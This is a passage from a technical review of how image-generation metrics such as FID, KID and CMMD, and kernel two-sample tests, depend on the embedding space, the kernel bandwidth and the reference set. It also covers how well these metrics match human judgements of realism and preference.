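Other evidence suggests that CLIP's vectors do reflect the quality of a file. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, processed photographs in known ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the vectors of 47 frozen encoders. Encoders trained on images and text, including versions of CLIP, did best. Some exceeded 80 percent accuracy in identifying the level of JPEG compression, the amount of sharpening and the amount of resizing. Guessing would give 17 percent for compression, which had six levels, and 33 percent for the other two. Encoders trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, generally did worst. Ramos and colleagues suspect that this is because encoders like DINOv2 are trained on heavily altered versions of each image and learn to disregard the alterations, while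 CLIP mostly is not.

A linear classifier can find a trace that barely changes the value of a Gaussian kernel, so high classifier accuracy does not guarantee a large MMD². But the traces also affect distances between embeddings. Ramos and colleagues checked whether each Flickr photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or other). In one CLIP space 70 percent of the neighbours did, compared with 54 percent in DINOv2.

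This suggests that CLIP can detect such things even though captions rarely mention them, contrary to what was expected. Like the VAE latents, CLIP may therefore have picked up differences between the human and Stable Diffusion image files.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) proposed CMMD in *Rethinking FID*, partly because FID had failed to detect visible damage to images. They encoded images from Muse, a text-to-image model, with VQGAN, a network that represents an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They then replaced each token with a random one with probability 0.2 and decoded the result. The images became visibly worse, and CMMD, measured against real photographs from MS-COCO, rose from 0.721 to 1.190. FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02, which would normally indicate better images. CMMD also increases with noise, blur and JPEG compression, according to the paper's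 supplement, *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024).

FID responds to ordinary noise and blur, as Jayasumana and colleagues acknowledge, so Inception-v3 detects some kinds of damage. Because FID and CMMD differ in both the network and the statistic, the token experiment does not show whether FID missed the damage because of Inception or because of the Fréchet distance.

CMMD uses a kernel with a fixed bandwidth of 10 on vectors of length 1, which can never be more than 2 apart. At these distances the kernel is almost linear in squared distance, so MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the two mean vectors divided by 100. CMMD multiplies this by 1,000 for readability, so a score of 0.721 corresponds to means about 0.27 apart, and 1.190 to means about 0.34 apart. The token experiment therefore measured how far scrambling moves the average CLIP vector.

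Jayasumana and colleagues also used the paired design when they compared distorted copies of the 30,000 MS-COCO photographs with the originals. The pairing does no harm here because the handicap is at most about 0.001 on CMMD's scale, given so many images and such a wide kernel, and nobody computed a p-value from the result.

### One direction in the Fréchet distance

Distortion experiments ask whether a space registers a chosen change. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, work in the other direction: they start from a measured distance and ask which differences produced it. The Fréchet distance has a physical reading that makes this possible. Move the Gaussian fitted to the real vectors onto the one fitted to the generated vectors, with as little total movement as possible. If T(x) is the place where the point x ends up, the Fréchet distance is the average squared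 movement, and the part of it along a direction w of length 1 is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb E\left[\left(w\cdot(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

For any full set of perpendicular directions, these parts add up to the whole.

Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MS-COCO, where FID was 14.6. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24.0 percent of the FID, and the next two accounted for 3.8 and 2.5 percent. To interpret the first direction, they wrote pairs of opposite descriptions for 24 photographic concepts, used CLIP to find the real photographs that best fitted each description, and compared the Inception vectors of the opposite groups. The first direction ran mostly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. The generated images lay 0.69 standard deviations further towards the simple end than the real ones.

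The second direction mixes brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. The real and generated images had matching averages along it, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the real ones, so the generator produced too narrow a range of lighting.

In DINOv2 space, the leading direction again pointed towards simple compositions. It accounted for 14.0 percent of the distance, and the generated images were 2.2 standard deviations from the real ones along it. Measured in standard deviations, this shift was about three times as large as in Inception space, but it made up a smaller share of the score. The label also fits the DINOv2 direction less well, since a combination of the 24 concepts accounts for only about 17 percent of its squared length, compared with about 55 percent for the Inception direction. Both spaces therefore show roughly the same kind of difference, but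 the similarity may not extend much further.

A larger distance does not necessarily mean worse images. When Lee and Kim raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, the images scored better individually on an automatic quality measure, but FID went up. Two thirds of the increase lay along the same direction, because the images had become even simpler. This may also help explain the result with the scrambled tokens. If Muse's images were also less cluttered than the MS-COCO photographs, adding random clutter would have moved them closer to those photographs. This cannot be the full explanation, because FID also changed erratically when Jayasumana and colleagues scrambled the MS-COCO photographs themselves.

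The generic prompt behind AI-ArtBench left the composition to the generator, so a curator who finds a large distance in Inception or DINOv2 space might be measuring composition when she meant to measure brushwork. Lee and Kim did not decompose a distance between paintings, however.

The choice of space can even reverse which difference dominates. Lee and Kim compared two kinds of damage to real video clips, one that distorted every frame in the same way and one that varied between frames, causing flicker. With features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, directions linked to the look of single frames accounted for more of the flickering clips' distance than directions linked to flicker. With features from VideoMAE-v2, which was trained without labels, the directions linked to flicker accounted for more.

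### Textures

The closest evidence on brushwork comes from *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (Zhao and Simoncelli, 2026). Zhao and Simoncelli cut thousands of crops from each of nine photographs of textures such as grass, pebbles and marble, and generated imitations with three methods. Two crops of the same photograph should look more alike than a real crop and an imitation. They used this expectation to check three perceptual metrics, with 10,000 pairs for each comparison.

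The two real crops were the closest pair under DreamSim for seven of the nine textures. They were closest for four under DISTS, which was designed to compare texture as well as structure, and for none under LPIPS. LPIPS probably did worst because it compares images position by position. Blades of grass in two real crops do not line up, so the LPIPS distance between them is about as large as the distance between real and imitation grass. The check assumes that people would see the real crops as more alike, which is plausible, but Zhao and Simoncelli didn't test this with people.

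It would be a mistake to infer that a two-sample test with LPIPS must miss imitation texture. A metric can rank pairs wrongly and still separate groups. Because LPIPS is a squared Euclidean distance, its averages obey

$$2\,\overline{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(\text{real, fake})-\overline{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(\text{real, real})-\overline{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(\text{fake, fake})\ge 0$$

For grass, the average LPIPS distance was 0.288 between two real crops and 0.272 between a real crop and an imitation by one of the methods. The average between two imitations can then be at most 2 × 0.272 − 0.288 = 0.256, so these imitations varied less than real crops in LPIPS space. MMD² may not be the best way to detect this difference. Chen explains that when vectors have many dimensions and mainly the spread changes, similarity can rise within one group and fall within the other, and the two effects largely cancel in MMD².

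### The missing tests of VAE latents

Nobody seems to have changed the colour, sharpness, position or content of a set of images by known amounts and reported the MMD² in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's VAE. In the closest experiment, from *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a different generative code, TiTok, which describes each image by 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. They counted how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurred in two sets of images, and measured the distance between the counts. As they distorted 1,000 images in ten steps, the distance rose steadily for every distortion they tried, including noise and the shuffling of blocks.

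So a code trained to reconstruct images can retain this kind of damage. But Jia and colleagues compared token counts, whereas a Gaussian kernel on VAE latents compares numbers cell by cell, and their result doesn't indicate how large the MMD² would be.

If the four numbers in each VAE latent cell vary equally, and a generator's tint adds half a standard deviation to one of them in every cell, the squared shift is one sixteenth of the total variance. The small-shift formula then gives an MMD² of roughly 0.30/16, or 0.019. Mukherjee and Chang measured 0.018 between human art and Latent Diffusion in VAE latent space. A uniform tint of this size could therefore account for the entire score, though the match doesn't show that Latent Diffusion's pictures have one.

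A change of position can greatly alter the distance between two pictures in a space but barely affect a comparison of two collections. Suppose every painting contains one small figure, equally likely to stand in any of the grid's 64 columns, and a generator puts each figure one column too far to the right, wrapping from the last column to the first. Each latent moves, but the distribution stays the same because every column is still equally likely, so MMD² is zero. Real paintings have edges and preferred layouts, so the shifts would not cancel out perfectly.

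The table below gathers these results. M marks a measured entry, and E marks one that is only expected from how the space works. The measurements come from permutation tests, scores, classifiers and comparisons of pairs, so not all of them apply directly to an MMD test. The table also doesn't give the number of images a test would need to detect a difference that a space "shows".

| Change to one group | CLIP | LPIPS | DreamSim | VAE latents | Inception-v3 or DINOv2 |
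|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | Shows (M) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | Inception shows (M) |
| Blur | Shows (M) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | Inception shows (M) |
| JPEG compression | Shows (M) | Shows (E) | Weak (E) | Shows (E) | DINOv2 weaker than CLIP (M) |
| Watermark | Undecided, because of the paired copies | Shows (E) | Weak (E) | Shows (E) | Weak (E) |
| 20 percent of VQGAN tokens replaced | Shows (M) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | FID with Inception falls (M) |
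| Imitation texture | Weak (E) | Ranks pairs wrongly, 9 of 9 textures (M) | Ranks pairs correctly, 7 of 9 (M) | Weak (E) | Weak (E) |
| Uniform tint | Weak (E) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | Shows (E) | DINOv2 weak (E) |
| Small shift of every picture | Hides (E) | Hides (E) | Hides (E) | Hides (E) | Hides (E) |
| Simpler compositions | Shows (E) | Weak (E) | Shows (E) | Weak (E) | Both show (M) |

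## How much depends on the statistic, the sample size and the reference set?

When Jayasumana and colleagues scrambled image tokens, CMMD rose and FID fell, but either the network or the statistic could have caused the difference. Separating the two requires changing one while holding the other fixed, which Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) did in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* for 41 generators trained on four image collections. Within any one encoder, the Fréchet distance (FD) and the kernel distance (KID's cubic kernel applied to that encoder's vectors) ranked the generators essentially the same way. Changing the encoder affected the results more. With Inception-v3, FD favoured an older family of generators over diffusion models, but with encoders such as DINOv2 it did not. Stein and colleagues concluded that these distances are all sensible "provided a good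 encoder is chosen".

That evidence comes from comparing whole generators, using FD values computed on 50,000 images. The curator has a few hundred paintings and may care about one particular difference, so she may need to worry about the statistic as well as the embedding, even though the evidence suggests that any reasonable statistic will do.

### Shifts, contractions and rotations

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski kept the embedding fixed and changed the vectors. In each run they drew two separate samples from one collection, altered the second by a known amount, and ran a permutation test at the 0.05 level. A *mean shift* moves every vector in the same direction by a tenth of the radius of the cloud they form. A *contraction* pulls every vector a tenth of the way towards the mean. A *rotation* turns the cloud about its mean, which changes the directions in which it is elongated but not its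 centre or total variance.

To make the comparison fair, they matched the changes by transport distance, the smallest typical movement that carries one cloud onto the other. The rotated cloud was at least as far from the original as the shifted one. These are the percentages of runs that rejected equality on Inception vectors, with 780 images per side (390 for the Fréchet distance):

| Change to one sample | Gaussian, median bandwidth | Cubic (KID) | Gaussian, narrow | MMDAgg | Fréchet distance |
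|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Contraction | 100 | 20 | 100 | Not run | 65 |
| Rotation | 15 | 15 | 52 | 100 | 80 |
| 30 percent stretch along the leading direction | 88 | 0 | 70 | 100 | Not run |

The 15 percent rejection rate for the rotation is 3 runs out of 20, where false alarms alone would produce about one. The two default kernels also rarely rejected in the music and audio spaces, at most 4 times in 20 runs.

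An approximation for wide bandwidths explains the pattern. If the means differ, MMD² with a Gaussian kernel is roughly ‖Δμ‖²/σ². If two Gaussian distributions have the same mean, that term vanishes and leaves

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_P-\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_Q)^2+2\,\|\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q\|_F^2}{4\sigma^4}$$

where the last norm adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. A contraction changes the total variance, so it contributes to the first part. A rotation contributes only to the second, which is small when many directions share the variance.

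In a Gaussian model with an effective dimension of 250, close to the figure Radzikowski and Modrzejewski give for Inception vectors, MMD² with the median heuristic is about 0.003 for the shift, 0.0017 for the contraction and 0.00001 for the rotation. With 780 images, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.00007, so the shift is about 44 standard deviations above zero, the contraction 24 and the rotation 0.14. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured 28.8, 20.3 and 0.6, in units of the variation between splits of the reference set.

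More images help because doubling their number halves the chance variation but leaves the true MMD² unchanged. Under the model, the rotation should reach two standard deviations at about 10,000 images per side. It was a little easier to detect in the real vectors, where the median-bandwidth test rejected in 3 of 20 runs with 2,500 images, 17 of 20 with 5,000, and every run with 10,000 or more.

The cubic kernel improved much less, with 2 rejections in 5 runs at 20,000. Its MMD² has an exact expansion:

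$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac3d\|\Delta\mu\|^2+\frac3{d^2}\|\Delta M_2\|_F^2+\frac1{d^3}\|\Delta M_3\|_F^2$$

M₂ contains the average products of two entries, and M₃ those of three, so KID depends on covariance. With unlimited images, a rotation would give a KID above zero, but with realistic numbers of images, chance variation in the whole sum hides this difference.

### Why the best kernel depends on the embedding

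Narrowing the bandwidth is the obvious remedy, since the covariance term grows as 1/σ⁴ and the mean term only as 1/σ². The "narrow" kernel in the table sets σ² to 0.05 times the median squared distance. Two vectors at the typical distance then score 0.00005, and two at half that distance score 0.08, so close pairs determine the result. In both the music and audio spaces, the test with this kernel detected the rotation in all 20 runs. With σ² at 0.01 times the median squared distance, the kernel was too narrow to detect even the mean shift reliably, and the test detected it in at most 4 of 20 runs.

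The median bandwidth can be a poor choice in low dimensions too. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) tested whether two-dimensional Gaussians differed by more than a set tolerance, using 150 points from each. Power was 90 percent at 0.3 times the median, 33 percent at the median and 4 percent at twice the median.

On Inception vectors, the narrow kernel detected the rotation only about half the time. A likely reason is that distances in a space of high effective dimension are nearly all alike, which leaves few close pairs. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski reduced the vectors to their 16 leading principal components, an even narrower kernel (0.02 times the median squared distance) detected the rotation in 18 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 runs with 128 components and in 3 with the full vectors.

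Switching to the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries without squaring them, did work on the full vectors. The kernel exp(−‖x − y‖₁/s), with s set to the median distance, detected the rotation in 20 of 20 runs. The same formula with Euclidean distance detected it in 5 of 20.

*Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) gives a theoretical reason by proving that, with many dimensions and few samples, Gaussian-kernel tests respond mainly to differences in the entries' means and in their total variance. If some entries vary more and others less, the changes can cancel in the total, so these tests can miss them. Tests based on ℓ1 distance respond to any difference in the distribution of a single entry.

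If vectors have two independent Gaussian entries, with standard deviations 1 and 3 in one group and 3 and 1 in the other, the average squared distance between two vectors is 20 both within and between groups. The average ℓ1 distance is 4.5 within a group and 5.0 between groups, so it distinguishes the two groups.

However, the ℓ1 kernel's advantage depends on the axes. If both clouds lay at 45 degrees to the axes, each entry would have the same distribution in both groups, and the average ℓ1 distances would be equal. Consistent with this, the ℓ1 kernel lost its advantage when Radzikowski and Modrzejewski replaced the Inception entries with principal components. It detected the rotation in 2 of 20 runs with 64 components and 5 of 20 with 256.

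The curator can't know in advance which kernel suits her paintings, but trying twenty and reporting the best would be cheating, because twenty independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. MMDAgg, an aggregated test, lets her try many kernels legitimately. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes it as a procedure that runs a test for each kernel in a collection and rejects if any of them passes its cut-off. The cut-offs are strict enough to keep the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level.

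With the software's default collection of Gaussian and ℓ1 kernels, MMDAgg detected the rotation in at least 90 percent of runs in every space Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried. It gave 13 false positives in 260 comparisons of unchanged samples, or 5 percent. With Gaussian kernels alone, it detected the rotation in Inception space in only 5 of 20 runs, so most of the detections there depended on the ℓ1 kernels.

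MMDAgg takes about 16 times as much computing time as a single kernel, which amounts to 10 seconds with 780 images per side and 24 minutes with 10,000. It also misses some differences. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski sorted each collection into ten clusters and removed half of the cluster whose loss moved the mean least, to much the same effect as a generator producing too few images of one kind, such as half as many seascapes as it should. None of the four kernel methods in the table, including MMDAgg, detected this in more than 7 of 50 runs, and the Fréchet distance detected it in at most 4 of 20.

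None of these tests used CLIP, DreamSim or VAE latents, so the curator can't simply copy the kernel that performed best. CMMD's wide kernel is some concern, because it responds almost entirely to the mean vectors and should barely be affected by a rotation. *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat* (2026) still uses CMMD's bandwidth.

A loss of variety would be easier to detect. For vectors of length 1, the total variance equals 1 − ‖μ‖², where μ is their mean, so the variance cannot fall unless the mean changes. Both statements follow from the formulas but still need to be tested on real CLIP vectors.

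### Matched moments and the direction of spread

The Fréchet distance did comparatively well on the rotation because it compares covariances directly, but it cannot distinguish two sets whose means and covariances agree. This is why Chen's noise images have an FID of only 24.7, against 58.6 for held-out photographs. The photographs score worse because two samples of 512 images never have quite the same covariance in 2,048 dimensions, whereas Chen tuned the noise to the sample used for the comparison. KID did not separate the noise from the photographs either, with values indistinguishable from zero for both sets.

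The tuning also meant that the noise images were not an independent sample, so Chen treats the permutation test's p-value of 0.002 as descriptive. A second experiment avoided this problem by drawing vectors independently from a two-peaked distribution with the same mean and covariance as real photographs' Inception vectors. With 2,000 vectors per side, FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for two real samples, but Chen's test rejected the null hypothesis in all 20 runs.

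Changing the embedding does not fix this. In DINO's space, vectors drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the reference photographs had an FD of 33.9, lower than the 76.5 for real held-out photographs.

Chen's test, ZID, also shows whether the generated images vary too little or too much. MMD² cannot, because it stays the same when the two groups are swapped. ZID uses both a weighted sum of the two within-group similarities, which carries the same information as MMD², and the difference between those similarities.

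Suppose a generator's vectors are 10 percent closer to their mean than the real ones, in a space with many dimensions. With the median heuristic, the average similarity is about 0.576 among real images, 0.639 among generated images and 0.607 between the two groups. MMD² is only 0.0017, because the averages within the two groups are about equally far from 0.607, in opposite directions, and nearly cancel. The difference between those two averages is 0.063, and its sign shows that the generated images are too alike. This difference also varies more by chance than MMD² does, so using it increases the test's power by less than it increases the statistic.

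ZID computes both quantities for three measures of similarity: a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, one at 0.175 times the median, and a score based on the ranks of nearest neighbours. It combines the six results and calibrates the total by shuffling the labels. It reports a direction only if the differences pass a separate permutation check and the measures with clear results agree. ZID gave no direction for the noise images because they looked too uniform at the median bandwidth, while the real photographs had more close pairs at the narrower one.

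With 200 images per side and Inception vectors reduced to 128 components, the percentages of runs that rejected equality were:

| Change to one sample | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the leading direction | 67 | 97 | 91 |
| 5 percent contraction | 8 | 6 | 97 |
| Added random spread | 7 | 7 | 68 |
| Two of ten image classes missing | 93 | 88 | 85 |

ZID has slightly less power to detect shifts and missing classes, but much more power to detect changes of spread. FID can fall when it should rise. With 2,500 images per side, it was 19.50 for unaltered vectors and 19.43 after a 10 percent contraction. Limited samples inflate FID, probably by less when the vectors are less spread out.

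The direction matters because opposite faults can produce similar scores. Chen varied the guidance of an image generator, a setting that makes it follow its instructions more closely but reduces variety. For one ImageNet class, FID was 40.9 at the lowest guidance and 38.4 at the highest, but ZID indicated too much spread at the lowest and too little at the highest.

### The reference set

A score also depends on the reference images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, which generally improved an automatic score of image quality. FID also improved when the reference set was FFHQ or CelebA-HQ, two collections of faces, but it got worse when the reference set was MS-COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet, which contain more varied photographs.

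They relate this to how tightly the reference vectors cluster, which they measure by each vector's distance to its 80th nearest neighbour. This density accounted for 71 percent of the variation between collections in how FID responded to extra steps, 76 percent for KID, and 83 percent for FD in DINOv2 space. So neither changing the statistic nor changing the embedding removed the dependence.

Part of the explanation is that FID tracks different properties on different datasets. Lee and Pak compared it with *precision*, the share of generated images that land near real ones, and *recall*, the share of real images that have generated ones nearby. On CelebA-HQ, precision accounted for 95 percent of the variation in FID and recall for almost none. On Flickr30K, precision accounted for 31 percent and recall for 85. A generator that makes better but less varied images can therefore get a better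 FID against CelebA-HQ and a worse one against Flickr30K. This fits Lee and Kim's finding that extra steps made images simpler, which moved them away from cluttered MS-COCO scenes.

The role of density is less certain. The pattern comes from only six collections, and largely from the contrast between the two sets of faces and the rest. MJHQ-30K is less dense than MS-COCO or ImageNet, yet its trend fell between theirs and that of the faces. The prompts also came from each collection, so the generated images changed along with the reference. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may generate some subjects better than others.

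The curator's choice of reference set partly determines what question she is asking. *Water Lilies* alone is a concentrated reference, while ten styles together are a varied one. *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat* compares generated anime with 1,000 real photographs, so it treats the result as a distance from photography.

Careless sampling can create a difference by itself. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared the second half of a music collection stored in genre order with the first half as the reference, every method rejected in all 20 runs. When duplicates made up 8 to 10 percent of one sample, the narrow kernel and MMDAgg also rejected in every run, but the median-bandwidth kernel seldom did. A curator with several scans of the same painting should remove the extras before using a more sensitive test.

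### Agreement on models, disagreement on changes

FD and the kernel distance can rank generators alike despite responding very differently to a rotation, because generated images differ from real ones in many ways at once, and by far more than these experimental changes. In Inception space, the gap between a diffusion model's images and its training images moved KID by 71 standard deviations, measured across reference splits, while the rotation moved it by less than one.

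Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested twelve combinations of embedding and real comparison. Every method detected the difference in all twelve, except the narrow kernel, which missed one. When gaps are this large, statistics with quite different blind spots can still rank the models in much the same order.

The agreement can break down for models that are closer together. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared two music generators, MusicGen and Stable Audio, with real recordings in one audio embedding space. The median-bandwidth kernel placed Stable Audio closer to the recordings in 19 of 20 subsamples, while the narrow kernel placed MusicGen closer in all 20. Only the bandwidth differed, and the data do not show which order is right.

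Mukherjee and Chang compared CLIP, DreamSim and VAE latents using a median-bandwidth Gaussian kernel and 250 images per group. At that sample size, the kernel responds mainly to shifts in the distribution and changes in its total spread. Despite the low MMD² in the VAE latents, the groups could therefore still differ substantially in which latent numbers vary together, and a test with other kernels might detect that difference.

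## Which space agrees best with human judgement?

One way to choose an embedding is to find the space whose distances best match human judgements of the images. For photographs, the largest experiment found that DINOv2, MAE and a large version of CLIP matched these judgements far better than Inception-v3. But its participants judged only whether single images looked real. When other researchers used people's preferences between images instead, most distances ranked recent generators incorrectly more than half the time.

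### Real or generated?

For their 2023 comparison of encoders, Stein and colleagues paid 1,036 participants to judge images from 41 generators. Thirteen of the generators were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on the faces in FFHQ and eight on LSUN-Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. At least 25 people judged each generator. They saw one image at a time, half from the generator and half from its training set, and said whether it was real. They had no time limit and learned the right answer after each response. Each participant's first 40 images were practice and the next 200 counted, which gave about 207,000 answers in all.

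The human error rate is the share of the 200 images that a participant got wrong. A generator whose images nobody can tell from real ones scores 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The best models reached 44 percent on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and 33 percent on ImageNet.

On every collection except the faces, diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than generative adversarial networks (GANs) did. GANs are an older family, in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to spot its output. FID did not reflect the difference. These are seven of the eleven ImageNet generators, with the most convincing first:

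| Generator | Family | Human error rate | FID | FD in DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, strong guidance | Diffusion | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 30.9% | 4.29 | 112 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 21.2% | 4.16 | 228 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 15.8% | 7.94 | 401 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 15.3% | 2.91 | 215 |

StyleGAN-XL has nearly the same FID as DiT, although people made about half as many mistakes with its images.

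A distance that tracked realism would have a strong negative correlation with the human error rate. For FID, the values in Stein and colleagues' tables give correlations of +0.37 on ImageNet, −0.13 on LSUN-Bedroom and −0.60 on FFHQ. Two of these correlations depend heavily on a single model. Without the strongly guided DiT, the ImageNet figure is −0.03, and without one weak face generator, the FFHQ figure is −0.24. FID followed people's judgements well only on CIFAR-10.

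The correlation on ImageNet is −0.77 in DINOv2 space. With eleven generators, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.94 to −0.31, so small differences between the better encoders mean little.

Stein and colleagues report that CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 and MAE all agreed with people far better than Inception did. SwAV, an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels, did relatively poorly, although earlier researchers had proposed it as a replacement for Inception. On ImageNet, base-size CLIP models correlated much less with human judgement than the larger ViT-L/14 did, so a result for one version of CLIP may not hold for another.

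They recommend DINOv2, partly because of heat maps that show which regions of an image most affect the Fréchet distance. In their maps, CLIP's distance depended mostly on a few main objects or facial features, and DINOv2's on the structure of the whole image. *Analyzing the Feature Extractor Networks for Face Image Synthesis* (Sarıtaş and Ekenel, 2024) includes similar maps for faces, which are less favourable to DINOv2. A smaller, later version of DINOv2 responded mainly to the lower face and the area outside the face, while CLIP responded to the upper centre of the face. The correlations are a better reason to choose DINOv2 than the heat maps.

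### Looking alike and looking real

DreamSim also agreed well with people in Stein and colleagues' experiment, except on ImageNet. The exception is puzzling because DreamSim was the only encoder in the study trained on human judgements.

However, DreamSim was trained on judgements of similarity, which differ from judgements of realism. If people were shown a photograph of a dog, a generated copy in which the dog has an extra toe, and a real photograph of the same dog from behind, most would say that the copy looks more like the first photograph. If asked which images were real, they would reject the copy as soon as they noticed the toe. A similarity metric *should* place the copy close to the original, but a distance built on that metric will then barely increase when a generator adds toes. Stein and colleagues draw the same distinction between DreamSim's aim and their own. DreamSim's training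 votes also compared generated images only with one another, so they contained no examples of people telling real images from generated ones.

A simpler possible explanation is that DreamSim relies partly on base-size CLIP models, which did poorly on ImageNet by themselves. Testing DreamSim's three networks without their training on human votes would help separate the explanations, but Stein and colleagues did not include that version.

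Stein and colleagues tested most of the encoders on the patch-similarity judgements behind LPIPS. MAE and data2vec, which both learned by predicting hidden parts of images, matched those judgements best. SimCLR, which learned to give similar vectors to heavily altered copies of an image, matched them worst. Yet Stein and colleagues do not name data2vec among the encoders that agreed well with people about realism, so an encoder that matches human judgements of similarity may not match human judgements of realism.

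### Which image do people prefer?

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, used people's preferences between images made from the same prompt. This brings in something that an ordinary Fréchet distance ignores. Suppose a generator draws a cat whenever the prompt asks for a dog, and a dog whenever it asks for a cat. Its images as a group could still match the reference set perfectly. Koo and colleagues therefore compare the real images r and the generated images g separately for each prompt x, and average over prompts:

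$$\mathrm{cFreD}=\mathbb E_x\left[\|\mu_{r|x}-\mu_{g|x}\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{r|x}+\Sigma_{g|x}-2(\Sigma_{r|x}\Sigma_{g|x})^{1/2}\right)\right]$$

The method needs only one image per prompt because it models image and text vectors as jointly Gaussian and estimates each prompt's mean and covariance from how the two vary together.

They compared this score, computed with DINOv2 image vectors, with three human rankings. HPDv2 covers nine generators and real photographs, and Parti-Prompts covers four generators. For the third, they generated images from 1,000 MS-COCO captions with nine recent models, including FLUX, and took the human ranking from a public leaderboard. The first three columns of numbers are squared correlations, and the last is the share of model pairs that each score put in the right order:

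| Score | HPDv2 | Parti-Prompts | MS-COCO captions | Pairs in order, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 42% |
| FD in DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 36% |
| CMMD | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 31% |
| cFreD | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 67% |

The correlations in this table are squared, so they don't show whether the relationship was positive or negative. The 0.29 for DINOv2 on MS-COCO comes from a correlation of +0.54 between distance and popularity, which means the models people liked better tended to be further from the reference photographs. On Parti-Prompts, all four scores ranked the four generators in the same order as people did, so the correlations differ only because the scores were spaced differently.

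The high figures for HPDv2 are also partly due to the choice of reference. For HPDv2 and Parti-Prompts, Koo and colleagues used the image people liked most for each prompt as the reference. A popular generator therefore supplied more of the reference set, which would tend to lower its distance in any space. This choice put real photographs at a disadvantage. People ranked them second of the ten sources in HPDv2, but they came seventh by FID and by the DINOv2 distance.

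The MS-COCO comparison doesn't have this problem, and the agreement there is poor. The leaderboard's voters may not favour pictures that resemble everyday photographs.

The supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* lists 46 image encoders and pairs 43 of them with each of 43 text encoders. On HPDv2, most image encoders gave high correlations with human judgement, but MAE and SAM, a network built to outline objects, gave lower ones. On the MS-COCO captions, correlations ranged only from about 0.00 to 0.30, and only the DINOv2 models were consistently among the stronger ones. Larger networks were not reliably better. The average correlation was 0.32 for the "giant" size class and 0.09 for "gigantic", the next size up.

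DINOv2 did comparatively well in both studies, while MAE did well on realism but less well on preference. Preference depends partly on whether a picture fits its prompt, and MAE's features may not capture that very clearly because the model is trained to fill in missing pixels.

### Codes used for generation

Neither study tested VAE latents. The closest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who compared their token-count distance with human ratings as well as with distortions. Like VAE latents, TiTok's tokens are compressed codes for reconstructing images. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on HPDv3, which covers nine generators and real images, and AGIQA, which covers six generators.

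| Score | Space | HPDv3 | AGIQA, as published | AGIQA, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | TiTok | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Fréchet distance | DINOv2 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| FID | Inception-v3 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| KID | Inception-v3 | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Fréchet distance | CLIP | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The last column recalculates the AGIQA correlations because the published values don't follow from the scores and ratings printed beside them. Token counts still rank first after recalculation, but only just ahead of CMMD, and six generators are too few to separate the two. The HPDv3 correlations for token counts and DINOv2 do follow from the printed scores, but the gap between 0.87 and 0.78 comes from a few changes in a ranking of ten.

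The human rankings may also contain errors. GLIDE, an early diffusion model, comes last of ten in Jia and colleagues' table for HPDv3 and first of ten in Koo and colleagues' table for HPDv2. A mislabelled model in one of the tables seems a more likely explanation than differences in people's tastes.

The token counts may be useful for art. Jia and colleagues also built a collection of 210,000 images in 62 visual forms, including watercolours, oil paintings and scientific diagrams, and had experts rate them. Across 21 of these forms, the token distance had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, while FID did markedly worse on sketches and collages. The token distance also stabilised with about 1,000 images, compared with more than 10,000 for FID.

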